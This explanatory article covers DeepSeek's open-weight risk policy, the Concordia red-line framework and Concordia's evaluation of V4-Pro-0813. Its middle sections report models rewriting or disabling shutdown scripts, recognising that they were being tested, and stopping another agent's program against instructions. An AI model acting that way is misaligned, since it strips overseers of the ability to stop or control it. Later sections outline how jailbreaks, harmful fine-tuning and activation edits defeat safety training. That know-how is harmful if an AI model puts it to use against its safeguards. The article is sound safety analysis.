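DeepSeek took its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute. They published the first version in July 2025 and the second a year later. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes. As a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversee it more closely. Crossing a red line can lead the developer to restrict further development or release.

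One red line in biology is making it easier for people to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. To see how close a model is to crossing it, the framework recommends tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about dangerous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory research. High scores on these tests are only a warning sign, since answering questions is easier than making a pathogen.

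The Shanghai laboratory also tests models against the framework and publishes the results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in February. The tests have covered self-replication, strategic deception and models secretly working together.

The main framework does not suit open weights well. Many of its protections near a yellow line assume that the developer can check who its customers are, filter their requests and watch how they use the model. In their companion guide, Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones instead:

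- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody alters the model, so the developer can release the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with protections, so the developer releases the model in stages or gives access to approved users.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line, so the developer suspends the release.

The paper argues that developers should set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. The provider of a closed model can serve a hospital and refuse a gang, but both can download an open model. Most members of the gang don't need technical skills, because one expert can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else.

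Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the guide leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. An outside test the previous month had given DeepSeek a good reason to include the risk in its policy.

### Concordia's test of V4 Pro

On 25 November 2026 Concordia published an evaluation of V4-Pro-0813, the August version of DeepSeek's flagship. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. Concordia also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and it wrote the open-weight guide with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's.

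The evaluators tested the model through an API, with and without service-side safeguards. They compared it with the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also looked for signs that the model had seen the test questions during training, detected that it was being tested or found a shortcut.

The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested (Concordia counts biological and chemical risks separately). It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It was less likely than its predecessor to try to persuade people on harmful topics, but still much more likely to do so than the other models.

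The model's response to being shut down was more worrying. In tests without service-side safeguards, it rewrote the shutdown script to keep running in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with safeguards. The higher rate is the one that matters for open weights, because people can run them without those safeguards.

Concordia advises caution about these figures. The model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, including in the shutdown test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle to solve. The figures therefore cannot predict how often the model would resist a real shutdown.

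Fangcun found something similar when it ran 34 evaluations on a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, which suggests that it was mostly trying to finish its task, not to survive. But clear instructions do not always work. In another test, the model was told to leave another agent's program alone and stopped it anyway to free up memory.

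The Concordia result also shows a weakness in DeepSeek's tiers, which the company published eight days later. V4-Pro-0813 was less capable than the best open models in every area, so it would probably be rated L1 in all of them. DeepSeek could then release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it had interfered with its own shutdown. The tiers measure ability, so a tendency to interfere with shutdown does not raise a model's tier. DeepSeek does test for such tendencies, but it considers them only in its ordinary safety assessment, and it has not published the standard for passing.

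Concordia's evaluation was also limited because it used only an API, so its results do not show what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the evaluation, write that a proper audit of an open model needs full access to its weights, and that fine-tuning it to cause harm is a necessary step before release. DeepSeek's own tests without service-side safeguards would have the same limit unless the company also fine-tunes the model, and neither 刘 nor ChinaTechNews mentions a requirement to do so.

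### How long do built-in protections last?

A developer can also build protections into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests, so that they come with every copy of the model. In Concordia's evaluation, attackers who adjusted their jailbreaks to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Service-side safeguards recovered 18 to 47 of those points. Stan notes that the American research group FAR.AI also found V4 Pro's built-in protections brittle in high-risk areas.

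Tse and colleagues review research showing that someone with a model's weights can undo its safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples, without needing a clever prompt. An attacker can even get the model to produce the examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data for its own business may also, without anyone noticing, make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

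Some researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but in many cases their methods only hide it. Other researchers have recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing particular directions in the model's activations. Newer methods aim to make such tampering nearly as much work as training the model again, but none yet does so reliably. Developers can also overestimate a protection if they test it only against weak attacks.

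Leaving dangerous material out of the initial training data works better than patching a model after training, because a model can't be made to remember what it never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much more strongly than patched ones. The filtered models did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still paste a dangerous document into the conversation or let the model look one up. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities.

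This last problem is probably worse for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but hacking skill overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot cut hacking material before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this may have removed only specialised techniques and left much of the underlying skill. Outsiders can test this by fine-tuning the published weights on hacking tasks and seeing how quickly the model improves.

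Under DeepSeek's policy, an L2 release should rely first on protections that still work after people download the model. Filtering the training data is currently the best candidate, but DeepSeek has to do that before training and assigns the tier only after the model is finished. If the model is unexpectedly good at hacking, DeepSeek can retrain it at great expense, keep the weights private or use a weaker method.
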